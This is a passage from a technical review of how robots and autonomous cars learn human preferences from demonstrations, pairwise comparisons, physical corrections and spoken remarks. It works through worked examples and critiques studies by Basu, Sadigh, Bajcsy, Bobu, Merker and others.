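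Many participants also misjudged how they drove. In each test, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the correlation between preference and perceived similarity was 0.86. But 46% to 67% failed to identify their real style, and the correlation between their real style and the one they believed was theirs was 0.40. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, although the car was replaying that participant's own driving.

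### Why a driver's weights might be wrong for a passenger

If Basu and colleagues are right, a car could perfectly infer the weights behind someone's driving, satisfy Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and still drive in a way that person dislikes. More demonstrations would not help, because the car would only estimate the same unwanted weights more precisely.

A defender of learning from demonstrations could reply that a passenger has the same weights as a driver but is in a different situation. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Suppose that following closely saves someone 2 minutes, and that being near another car has a cost equivalent to 1 minute. When driving, they follow closely. When they are a passenger, having no brake pedal might add a cost of 3 minutes whenever the gap is short, so they would want the car to hang back.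 Both choices fit a single cost function, so the person's preferences can be stable. However, the extra cost never arises while they are driving, so demonstrations can't reveal its weight, and a robot can't reliably learn what they want as a passenger from how they drive.

Alternatively, people may drive less carefully than they mean to, which would explain why they liked the style they believed was theirs. If they always brake later than they intend to, IRL will wrongly treat this as a preference. The evidence for this explanation is ambiguous, though. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same short survey, so they may have decided that a car drove like them because they liked it.

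The simulator could also have distorted the comparison. It had no motion feedback, so participants could see a hard brake on the screen but couldn't feel it throw them forward. They typically rated the drive's similarity to their everyday driving +1 on a scale from −3 to +3. They also had only four driving styles to choose from, so the one they preferred may not have been the one they wanted.

The best style may also change during a trip. In Basu and colleagues' data, the difference between preferred and own style varied significantly from test to test. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues report in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* that preferences depend on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car. Matching the car's personality to the rider's also has limits. In the University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated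 vehicle*, riders felt least safe when they were highly agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable but the car seemed less so. The researchers recommended giving cars these traits in general, although one researcher also imagined cars that adjust to each rider.

Pooling many drivers does not remove the problem. According to Koev's (2026) master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, using IRL to fit one reward to a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers may produce an arbitrary average or favour one of the styles. If a minority of the demonstrations are hostile, the reward partly reflects the aims behind them, and the car crashes more often than a safe driver would.

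Koev therefore lets the designer choose how much weight the car gives to its effect on nearby vehicles relative to its own progress. A penalty pulls the learned reward towards that choice, while the car still learns how traffic moves from the demonstrations. The method changed the car's behaviour as intended in two grid worlds and a simulated intersection, all with artificial drivers. Regulators can see the designer's choice, but the passenger has no say in it.

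### Asking which ride is better

A passenger who can't demonstrate the ride they want may still recognise it, so Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred. Each answer updates the robot's probabilities for the weights, as in the search mission. Weights in the half-space that conflicts with the answer become less likely, but they aren't ruled out as they were by the cyclist's choices.

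An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Suppose that avoiding a hard brake is worth 1, 2, 4 or 5 minutes to a passenger, with equal probability. If the robot asks whether they would spend 3 minutes to avoid one, a reliable answer rules out two of the four values. If it asks about a minute and a half, the answer rules out three values a quarter of the time and one otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Sadigh and colleagues had the robot construct the pair of physically possible trajectories expected to rule out the largest volume of possible weights. In a driving simulation, this method found the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them.

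When answers are unreliable, counting the volume removed can mislead. The next table shows the noisy-rational rule applied to the same four candidates, with the weight of a minute and the rationality coefficient both set to 1.

| Question | Chance of choosing fewer hard brakes if one is worth 1, 2, 4 or 5 minutes | Probability removed by either answer | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical rides | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
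| 3 extra minutes to avoid 1 hard brake | 0.12, 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.32 bits |
| 6 extra minutes to avoid 2 hard brakes | 0.02, 0.12, 0.88, 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.67 bits |

The third column shows the total probability lost when each candidate's probability is multiplied by the chance of the answer. The useless question scores the same as the other two because its answer is a coin toss, which halves every candidate's probability. Information gain avoids this by taking the robot's uncertainty about the answer before asking and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the weights. A question scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

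The question about 6 minutes has the same trade-off rate as the one about 3, but the larger difference makes it easier to answer and more informative. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) builds a method on this point, noting that a robot that only tries to reduce its own uncertainty may ask questions people struggle with. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal in tests with simulated users. Information gain needed less data, and it led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

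People have answered long series of these questions. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving when the speed was fixed and the system controlled only the steering. Most users' weights were very similar, but two users seemed to accept a higher risk of collision. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten users answered 150 questions for each task. The robot prepared ten questions at a time because working out a new one after every answer was slow.

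*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a system that asks the person questions during the drive instead. It may ask whether to slow down or overtake on the right when the better choice depends on how aggressive the person is. In simulated driving, it needed fewer questions than two alternatives and scored higher. The researchers then repeated the test with 22 people.

Comparisons don't require anyone to drive in the style they want, which removes the main obstacle that Basu and colleagues found. But they may not capture a passenger's view, because someone watching two animated cars from above may overlook a hard brake that they would hate to feel.

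### Cutting the region in half

Shi and Knox put such questions at the end of a longer process. The designer first asks why each aim matters, and keeps asking until the answers are basic enough. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then finds something measurable for each aim, such as the trip's duration in seconds or the passenger's rating of the ride.

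The next step removes duplicates by drawing the causal links between these measures. A measure counts as covered if it is in the chosen set or if all its direct causes are covered. If hard braking were the only cause of both discomfort and spilled coffee, the reward would need to include only hard braking. An efficient algorithm finds the smallest set that covers everything of interest. But if discomfort also depends on not being in control, and nobody draws that link, the reward will leave out control.

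The last step finds the weights by repeated halving, starting from a box of possible weights and cutting through a central point each time. The number of questions is on the order of

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε.

Here n is the number of attributes, R is the size of the initial box and ε is the acceptable error. κ measures how much the region has to shrink, adjusted for the number of attributes. For six attributes, a box of size 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 600 and n log κ is about 38. Making the error ten times smaller raises n log κ to 52, while doubling the number of attributes raises it to 85, so the number of questions grows more slowly with precision than with attributes. "On the order of" leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show only how the number of questions grows, not how many a person would face.

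The bound assumes that every answer is correct. Because each cut passes through the remaining region, either answer leaves part of that region, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage over methods that must resolve conflicts, but it also means that mistakes can't be detected from the answers. Suppose that avoiding a near-collision is worth 3 minutes to the cyclist and that the remaining interval runs from 2 to 5. When a question tests 3.5, the cyclist mistakenly gives the answer that implies a higher value. Even if they answer every later question correctly, the interval narrows toward 3.5 instead of 3.

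If people err on 5% of questions, the chance of at least one mistake in 38 is about 86%. The real error rate may be higher towards the end, when the remaining candidates are so similar that the person hardly cares which ride they get. Sadigh and colleagues' approach can recover from a mistake because it never rules any weights out. To help people answer, Shi and Knox can make the two options differ more and round the numbers so they are easier to read. They report no experiment, so it is unclear how well their method would work with real people.

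### Testing whether the weights are close enough

The passenger still needs to know whether the car has learned enough. A common check is to count how many new comparisons the weights predict correctly. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), 15 licensed drivers each answered 75 extra comparisons for this purpose. This score counts all wrong predictions equally, whether they concern a slightly slow lane change or a crash.

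*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard based on consequences. A robot is ε-value aligned if, from every starting state, the person loses at most ε of expected reward by letting the robot act instead of following the best policy. Suppose that avoiding a near-collision is worth 3 minutes to the cyclist, but the robot's estimate is 4. The robot might take a 3.9-minute detour to avoid one, which leaves the cyclist 0.9 minutes worse off. The loss in choices of this kind is never more than 1 minute, so the robot passes if ε is 1, even though its estimate is a third too high.

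For exact alignment, where ε is zero, Brown and colleagues turn the person's weights into a short test. For every state, they subtract the attribute totals of each worse action from those of a best action. A robot passes if its weights give every difference a strictly positive reward. If the cyclist only faced Monday's and Tuesday's choices, the test would have two questions, and any robot with a rate strictly between 2 and 5 minutes would pass. A robot with all its weights at zero would fail because it would be indifferent where the cyclist has a preference.

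Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the test can be very short. In one grid world, a robot must reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point on each ordinary square and 50 in the water. Two comparisons are enough. One checks that the robot prefers finishing to wandering, and the other checks that it prefers wandering to getting wet. The test is easier than learning the robot's actual weights because it doesn't need to find them.

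These proofs assume that the robot optimises a weighted sum of the same attributes as the person. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. In that case, Brown and colleagues test a selection of important states, but a misaligned robot can still pass.

Most people can't state their weights, so the researchers also built tests from people's answers to comparisons. They left out comparisons where the estimated difference in value was below ε, so that a robot would not fail because of a trivial difference. With a simulated person in a driving task, the best tests classified every candidate robot correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 comparisons.

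A pilot with real people's answers reached 72% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on how many of the candidates were aligned, because a test that rejected every robot would also score 72% if only 28% of them were aligned. It also depends on how many of the errors were wrong approvals, which put passengers in misaligned cars, rather than wrong rejections, which waste good cars.

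## A robot arm corrected by hand

A person can correct a robot arm by taking hold of it and moving it while it works. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling such contact, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that this wastes information. People often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the weights it should give to competing costs. If the arm is carrying a mug high above a table and someone pushes the arm down, it should keep the mug low for the rest of the trip.

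### From a push to new weights

The weights apply to attribute totals over a whole trajectory, but a push happens at one moment, so Bajcsy and colleagues first estimate the trajectory the person would have preferred. They shift the robot's plan at the point of the push and bend the rest to follow smoothly. Suppose the plan passes through seven points, and the person presses the arm down by 15 cm at the middle one. In the version of this method in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same research, the two ends stay fixed and the seven points drop by 0, 5, 10, 15, 10, 5 and 0 cm.

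The robot then compares the attribute totals of the two paths and changes every weight by the same rule:

new weight = old weight + α × (total on the planned path − total on the corrected path).

If the push lowers an attribute's total, the person presumably minds that attribute more than the robot assumed, so the robot raises its weight. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for rewards rather than costs, which reverses the sign.) This is almost the same step as in the taxi study, but the planned path's total replaces the predicted total, and the corrected path's total replaces the observed one.

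The rule comes from the noisy-rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a corrected path is exponentially more likely the less it costs and the less effort it takes to push the robot onto it. An exact calculation would have to compare that path with every other path the person might have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. With a standard approximation, the log probability of the correction becomes the cost it saves minus a term for the person's effort. They add a prior that favours weights close to the robot's initial guess, and look for the weights that maximise

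w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … − [(w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + …]/(2α).

Each d is how much the push lowers an attribute's total, and each v is the initial guess for its weight. Setting the slope for the first weight to zero gives w₁ = v₁ + αd₁, which is the rule above. The effort term disappears because it doesn't depend on the weights. α is the variance of the prior, so a designer who trusts the initial guess should make it small.

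To plan in real time, the robot stores only its best guess of the weights and plans as though it were about to learn the true ones. It never chooses a movement in order to learn more about the weights, as an optimal robot in the cooperative game might. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between this shortcut and a more complete solution that they had to compute offline.

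Now suppose the person cares about the cup's height and its tilt. In the next table, height is in units of 10 cm and tilt is in units of 10 degrees, each summed over the seven points, and α is 0.2. The planned path keeps the cup level, 40 cm above the tabletop. The person presses the cup down as before, but also tips it slightly.

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the planned path | 28 | 0 |
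| Total on the corrected path | 23.5 | 3 |
| Planned minus corrected | 4.5 | −3 |
| Weight before the push | 1 | 2 |
| Weight after the push | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The robot plans the rest of its route with the new weights instead of just following the bent path, and it carries the cup lower. Losey and colleagues point out that a learned weight also applies where nobody has pushed. If the arm later crosses a second table, it will stay low there too.

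### Three household tasks

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. An arm with seven joints carried a cup for about 15 seconds. It started each of three tasks with a wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup in one task, lift it too high in another and carry it over a laptop in the third. Participants had to correct the error with as little pushing as possible. They attempted each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm under impedance control.

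With the learning arm, people pushed for less time and used less total force, and the robot's path came closer to the right one (p < 0.0001 for each). The ratings in the next table combine answers on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
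| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are significant, but the last is not. One participant said that after a hard push the learning arm seemed to "fall into another mode". The tests of time, force and path appear to treat 120 attempts as independent, although only ten people made them. The questionnaire produced one score per person for each arm and still showed large differences, so the benefit is probably real.

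The benefit is relative to an arm that learns nothing, and the participants were not teaching their own preferences. Bajcsy and colleagues couldn't measure what each person wanted, so they chose the right behaviour themselves and demonstrated it before the task. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known objective by pushing the arm, but it doesn't show that the arm would recover people's own weights. The arm's model also included only two attributes in each task, its speed and the one whose weight was wrong, so there was little room to misinterpret a push.

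### Learning about something the person didn't mean

Pushing an arm with seven joints in exactly one direction is hard. In the worked example, the person only wanted the cup lower, but the robot also reduced the weight on tilt from 2 to 1.4. Before the push, it would have raised the cup by 20 cm at one point to avoid 10 degrees of tilt. Afterwards it would raise the cup by only 7 cm to avoid the same tilt, compared with about 11 cm if it had changed the weight on height alone. Four pushes with the same side effect would make the weight on tilt negative unless the program prevented it, and the robot would then start tipping the cup on purpose.

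Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it by assuming that a person is trying to change only one attribute at any moment, though which one may vary from moment to moment. For each attribute, they work out how the totals of the robot's best path would change if only that attribute's weight changed. They then infer that the person probably meant to change the attribute whose pattern of changes best matches the push.

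Working out these patterns is also too slow for a moving arm, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes the total of its own attribute. The robot then updates only the weight of the attribute whose total changed most. In the example, the total changed by 4.5 for height and 3 for tilt, so the weights become 1.9 and 2, as the person intended.

Which attribute the robot picks depends on the units. If the table had measured tilt in single degrees, the total for tilt would have changed by 30 and the robot would have picked it. Losey and colleagues put all attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps, but someone who tips the cup far enough while lowering it will still teach the robot the wrong lesson about tilt and nothing about height. Under the original rule, the robot would at least have got the height right.

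Their second user study compared the two rules on a real arm. Changing one weight at a time worked better when several of the robot's weights were wrong, but the results were mixed when only one was.

### Corrections that no weights explain

Both rules assume that the robot's list includes whatever the person had in mind. Suppose someone pushes the cup away from their body, but the list contains only the cup's distance to the table and to the laptop. If the push also moves the cup away from the laptop, the robot will infer that the person is worried about the laptop.

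Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate the rationality coefficient β together with the weights, whereas most methods fix β in advance. A low β means that the person's behaviour looks nearly random whatever weights the robot tries, which suggests that the list of attributes is missing something. Because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β, Bobu and colleagues fix the overall length of the weight vector so that values of β are comparable.

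A small example shows how this protects the robot. Suppose a person can push the cup down toward the table, away from the laptop, or away from their own body. If they care only about keeping the cup near the table, the three resulting paths cost 0, 2 and 2. If they care only about keeping it away from the laptop, the costs are 2, 0 and 1, because pushing the cup away from the body also moves it slightly away from the laptop. The robot initially assigns equal probability to these two explanations. One version of the robot fixes β at 2, and the other assigns equal probability to β = 2 and β = 0.

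| What the person does | Robot's conclusion with β fixed at 2 | Robot's conclusion when β could be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes down once | 98% table | 79% table |
| Pushes down twice | Over 99% table | 90% table |
| Pushes away from the body once | 87% laptop | 56% laptop |
| Pushes away from the body twice | 98% laptop | 53% laptop |

With β fixed, the robot becomes more certain of the wrong explanation each time the person repeats the push. If the robot instead considers that β might be 0, it assigns that possibility a probability of 83% after one push away from the body and 94% after two, so its belief about the weights hardly changes. However, it also learns more slowly from a push it can explain.

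Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with an arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. It can weigh efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table, it found the right weights and gave the highest β the most probability. A real person's less tidy demonstration led to the same weights with a lower β. When a perfect demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot could not weigh, its belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, with β at its lowest. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier version with people pushing a real arm and reported less unintended learning.

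What the robot should do next depends on the job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one working alone next to a person could discard the push and carry on. Discarding the push protects the weights that are already right, but someone who wants the cup further from their body will have to keep pushing.

A low β can also result from either a clumsy person or a missing attribute, since both can make pushes look random. The robot would need to average over more pushes in the first case, and the attribute would need to be added to the list in the second. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may also explain a push fairly well with the attributes it has, even though the person meant something else, and treat the difference as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list grows, because a longer list can explain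 almost any single push. Only further, varied corrections would then reveal the mistake.

### Adding a spoken remark

People who push a robot could also say why. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), combines the push with whatever the person says at the time. A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, receives the remark, a description of the scene and the push's effect on each attribute. It outputs which attributes the remark concerns, how much each weight should change, and its confidence in those changes.

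For an attribute that the remark concerns, their rule amounts to a weighted average:

change in weight = (k × change from the push alone + change from the remark) / (k + 1).

The number k is small when the language model is confident and large when it is not. For attributes the remark isn't about, the rule makes the prior so tight that the weight hardly changes.

Suppose the person who pressed the cup down also says "keep it lower", and the language model outputs an increase of 1.5 in the weight on height, with a confidence that sets k to 0.5. The push alone would add 0.9 to that weight. Combining the two adds (0.5 × 0.9 + 1.5)/1.5, or 1.3. The weight on tilt stays at 2 even though the cup tipped. If the person only says "careful!", the model may mark both attributes as relevant, with low confidence. The result is then close to what the push alone would give, including the mistaken fall in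 the weight on tilt.

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with simulated people in one robot-arm task and four driving scenes. The error in the next table is the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to the same length. The middle error column is for a simpler method that uses the remark only to decide which weights the push may change.

| Simulated task | Push only | Push, with attributes picked by the remark | QuickLAP | Reduction from push only |
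|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Two-lane road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| The same road with a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several obstacles | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

Only two of the five tasks reached the reduction of over 70% claimed in the abstract, and the improvement was smallest on the roads with other cars. Even vague remarks reduced the average error over the driving scenes, from 0.51 with pushes alone to 0.28 when the simulated person also said "Be careful". The more specific "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17.

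Another variant used only the language model's proposed change, although the model's input still included the push's effect. In simulation, this variant was about as accurate as the full method. But when fifteen real people, all non-experts, corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel, pedals and their voice, QuickLAP made smaller errors than either pushes alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only variant (p = 0.015). Their remarks were much harder to match to attributes than the simulated ones had been. People said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any single attribute, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

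Participants also ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives and found it more understandable than learning from pushes alone, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable. As in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues, they taught the robot a behaviour that the researchers had shown them.

No one moved a real arm by hand in these tests. In a pilot study, 12 expert users moved a simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Recording a remark, transcribing it and querying the language model twice took roughly 3 to 6 seconds in the studies. That delay would matter more on a real arm, as the cup tasks at Berkeley lasted only 15 seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues think faster models could reduce it to under a second. They also assume that the language model's confidence is reasonably accurate, which they did not test separately.

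### When people step in

A person who watches a robot arm for eight seconds before correcting it also reveals something about how they judged its behaviour during that time. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use this evidence to learn a value function, which here gives a number for how good the robot's behaviour is at each moment. They collected 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real arm as it picked up and placed objects.

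Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into a set of comparisons, as if the person had answered questions about pairs of rides, and test four ways of doing so. Two use what happened after the person stepped in, and assume the person prefers the corrected path to the rest of the robot's plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. The other two use what happened before. One assumes the value falls steadily until the person steps in, as it would if people kept monitoring the robot and acted when enough had gone wrong. The other assumes the value rises to a peak and then drops, because a robot may make progress before it goes astray.

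People's real values are unknown, so Wang and Fitzgerald judge the learned values by two indirect tests. The first uses the learned values to infer where the person wanted the object to go. Its error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a distribution centred on the true goal, with zero as a perfect match. The second uses them to predict how many seconds remain before the person steps in. The results below come from the stage when the researchers chose between versions of the models.

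| Assumption behind the comparisons | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, neural network | Forecast error, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path is better as a whole | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path is better at each point | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls until the person steps in | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then falls | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the arm was most useful for inferring the goal, and the timing of their interventions was most useful for forecasting, so the researchers combined the point-by-point comparisons with the steadily falling value. The main baseline was a version of MILE, an earlier method that also learns from both kinds of evidence. MILE assumes that people step in when what they expect the robot to do is worse than what they would prefer by more than some threshold. The combination did significantly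 better than this baseline on both tests, and it worked about as well on people who were not in the training data.

Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. However, the combination was not significantly better than the falling-value model alone on either test, so the case for needing both is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The forecasts also provide only limited evidence about why people step in. Training required the falling-value model to produce values that decline as a correction approaches, so it is not surprising that they help predict the correction. The forecasts do show that an arm's movements contain signs of a coming correction. When the researchers shuffled the order of the values, the combined model and four of the other five models forecast less accurately. But every recording ended in a correction, so the models only had to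 predict when a person would step in, not whether.

Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, and the values can't be read as trade-off rates. The attributes are properties of the motion itself, such as how directly the arm heads for the goal and how early an observer could guess where it is going. A weighted sum of these attributes produced goal errors about 2 to 22 times as large as those from a neural network. Better attributes might have narrowed the gap, as "minutes walked in the rain" did for the commuter, but the researchers tested only one list of attributes.

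## A robot arm whose demonstrations leave an attribute open

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it across a table several times. They keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the cup. The robot's list of attributes already includes the laptop, but more demonstrations of the same kind would not settle whether the person cares about it.

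*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes that the robot look for such gaps and ask about them. An attribute is underspecified if the person cares about it but the demonstrations don't reveal its weight. Standard IRL assigns a low weight to an attribute that varies widely across demonstrations, and a weight near zero has the same effect on the robot's plans as leaving the attribute out of the objective. A robot that learned from these demonstrations might therefore later carry coffee right past the laptop.

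### One rationality coefficient per attribute

The usual noisy-rational model has a single rationality coefficient, which implies that people are equally careful about everything. When Bobu and colleagues estimated that coefficient from pushes, a low value could suggest that something was wrong, but not which attribute was involved. Merker and colleagues give every attribute its own coefficient. Written in terms of costs, the probability of a path is proportional to

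exp(−(β₁w₁x₁ + β₂w₂x₂ + … + βₙwₙxₙ)).

Each β measures how reliably the person acts on the weight next to it while demonstrating.

Suppose two paths are the same except that one runs closer to the laptop, which adds 2 units of closeness. Four people with different weights and levels of attention would choose between them as follows.

| Person | Weight on closeness | Coefficient | Weight × coefficient | Chance of taking the wider path |
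|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a lot, attention elsewhere | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a little, fully attentive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Cares a lot, partly attentive | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 73% |

As with a single coefficient, only the product of weight and coefficient affects the choice. The indifferent person and the distracted person would therefore produce the same data no matter how many demonstrations they gave, even though only the distracted person wants the robot to avoid the laptop.

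Merker and colleagues focus on coefficients near zero, but the example of the two people who choose the wider path 73% of the time shows that the ambiguity is more general. Separate coefficients don't cancel out of the trade-off rates as a shared one does, so the demonstrations can't determine even the rates without other information that fixes the coefficients.

### Testing how much each attribute varies

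The robot's first clue is that people tend to keep an attribute within a narrow range when they are controlling it. What counts as narrow depends on the units and the task, so Merker and colleagues determine it by simulation. They simulate a demonstrator for every combination of attended and ignored attributes (16 combinations for four attributes) and generate 20 demonstrations for each. They then repeatedly draw ten of the 20 and record the variance of every attribute. This gives two reference distributions of variance per attribute, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who ignore it. Both roughly follow a chi-squared distribution, the standard skewed curve for sample variances.

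Here is a small version with two attributes and five demonstrations.

| Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop (cm) | 12 | 35 | 20 | 48 | 30 | 192 |
| Tilt of the cup (degrees) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |

Suppose the simulations show that the variance of the laptop distance averages 40 when a demonstrator attends to it and 200 when they ignore it, and that the corresponding averages for tilt are 3 and 60. For five demonstrations, the chi-squared curve gives a sample variance s² the likelihood

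(4s²/v²) × exp(−2s²/v),

where v is the average variance under the assumption being tested. For the laptop, this is about 0.00003 with attention and 0.0028 without, so the data favour neglect by 87 to 1. For tilt, it is 0.21 with attention and 0.0026 without, which favours attention by 82 to 1.

The robot then compares every possible set of neglected attributes by multiplying the likelihoods. With equal prior probabilities, the results are:

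| Neglected attributes | Likelihood relative to "neither" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.1% |
| Laptop distance only | 87 | 97.7% |
| Tilt only | 0.01 | Under 0.1% |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.2% |

The robot picks the most probable set, so it will ask about the laptop.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are often correlated. If the laptop sits next to a person, someone who carefully avoids the person will also keep a steady distance from the laptop, and the test may wrongly count this as attention to the laptop. The test can also fail for attributes that never come up. Merker and colleagues note that an obstacle at the edge of the workspace may give a demonstrator no chance to show how to handle it. Its distance might then barely change between demonstrations, which the test would wrongly count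 as careful control.

Attributes that don't matter vary widely too, so with the test alone, the robot would ask about every apple and fork on the table. Each added attribute also doubles the number of sets to compare. To limit both problems, a language model, GPT-5.2, first judges which attributes are relevant to the task, and the robot tests only those.

### What the new demonstrations add

The robot next says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. It then uses maximum entropy IRL to fit a single set of weights to the old and new demonstrations. For the old demonstrations, it sets a low coefficient on the neglected attributes and a high one on the rest, and it does the opposite for the new ones.

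Suppose the low coefficient is 0 and the high one is 1, and that the old demonstrations, taken alone, fit best with products of 2 for tilt and 0 for the laptop, while the new ones fit best with 0 and 3. The robot takes the weight on tilt from the old demonstrations and the weight on the laptop from the new ones, which gives 2 and 3. If it pooled all the demonstrations under one coefficient, both weights would come out lower, because the old demonstrations would pull the laptop weight toward 0 and the new ones would do the same to the tilt weight.

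The trade-off rate of 3 to 2 still depends on the assumption that the person attended to the laptop in the new demonstrations as reliably as they attended to the cup in the old ones. If they were only half as reliable, the true weight on the laptop would be 6 and the rate would be 3 to 1. Merker and colleagues tune the two coefficients on simulated data. The new demonstrations can therefore show that the laptop matters, but the estimate of how much it matters compared with the cup partly reflects that tuning.

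The request also assumes that the laptop matters to the person. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop will probably still do something deliberate about it when told to focus on it, and the robot will learn a preference that the person doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the attribute matters.

### Simulated and human teachers

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The four relevant attributes were the distance to each, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the attributes, then up to five new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues judged each learned reward by taking the 20 test paths it ranked highest and scoring them with the true reward.

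Asking about the attribute that the variance test picked worked better than asking about random ones, and nearly as well as knowing the right answer in advance. The size of the gain varied when the demonstrator neglected two attributes. Neglecting height did little harm, because paths chosen for the other three attributes happened to do well on height too. The test setup favoured the method, because the simulated demonstrator ignored attributes exactly as the model assumes, and the reference distributions came from similar simulated demonstrators.

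Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm by guiding it by hand, each under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot just asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first performed the path it currently rated best. In the explanation condition, it named the attribute it was uncertain about. In each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected attributes, distance to a person and distance to a laptop, for a total of 216 demonstrations.

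| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward (as a share of the range from worst to best path) | −0.018 | −0.016 | 0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation condition led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. One participant who preferred the rollout found it easier to give the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", much as people do when they push a moving arm.

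Most of the gain appears to come from the separate coefficients. When Merker and colleagues fitted the demonstrations from the explanation condition without them, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they used separate coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They argue that only the explanation justifies the separate coefficients, because without it the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is a fair argument for asking, but the study gives only weak evidence that the explanation improved people's demonstrations.

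The explanation changed what people did. When the robot asked about the person, the standard deviation across participants in distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition. This fits the idea that they relaxed their control of attributes the robot hadn't mentioned. But their average distance from the person hardly changed, and they also varied more on the attribute the robot had named. The explanation identified that attribute without making clear what the robot needed to learn about it. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as possible.

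The study did not test whether the robot can detect inattention in people. The initial demonstrations were a fixed set, and the explanation always named the right attribute. The researchers told participants the four objectives and weighted those objectives equally when scoring the results, so participants were again teaching an assigned reward rather than their own.

### Using an instruction to mark what is irrelevant

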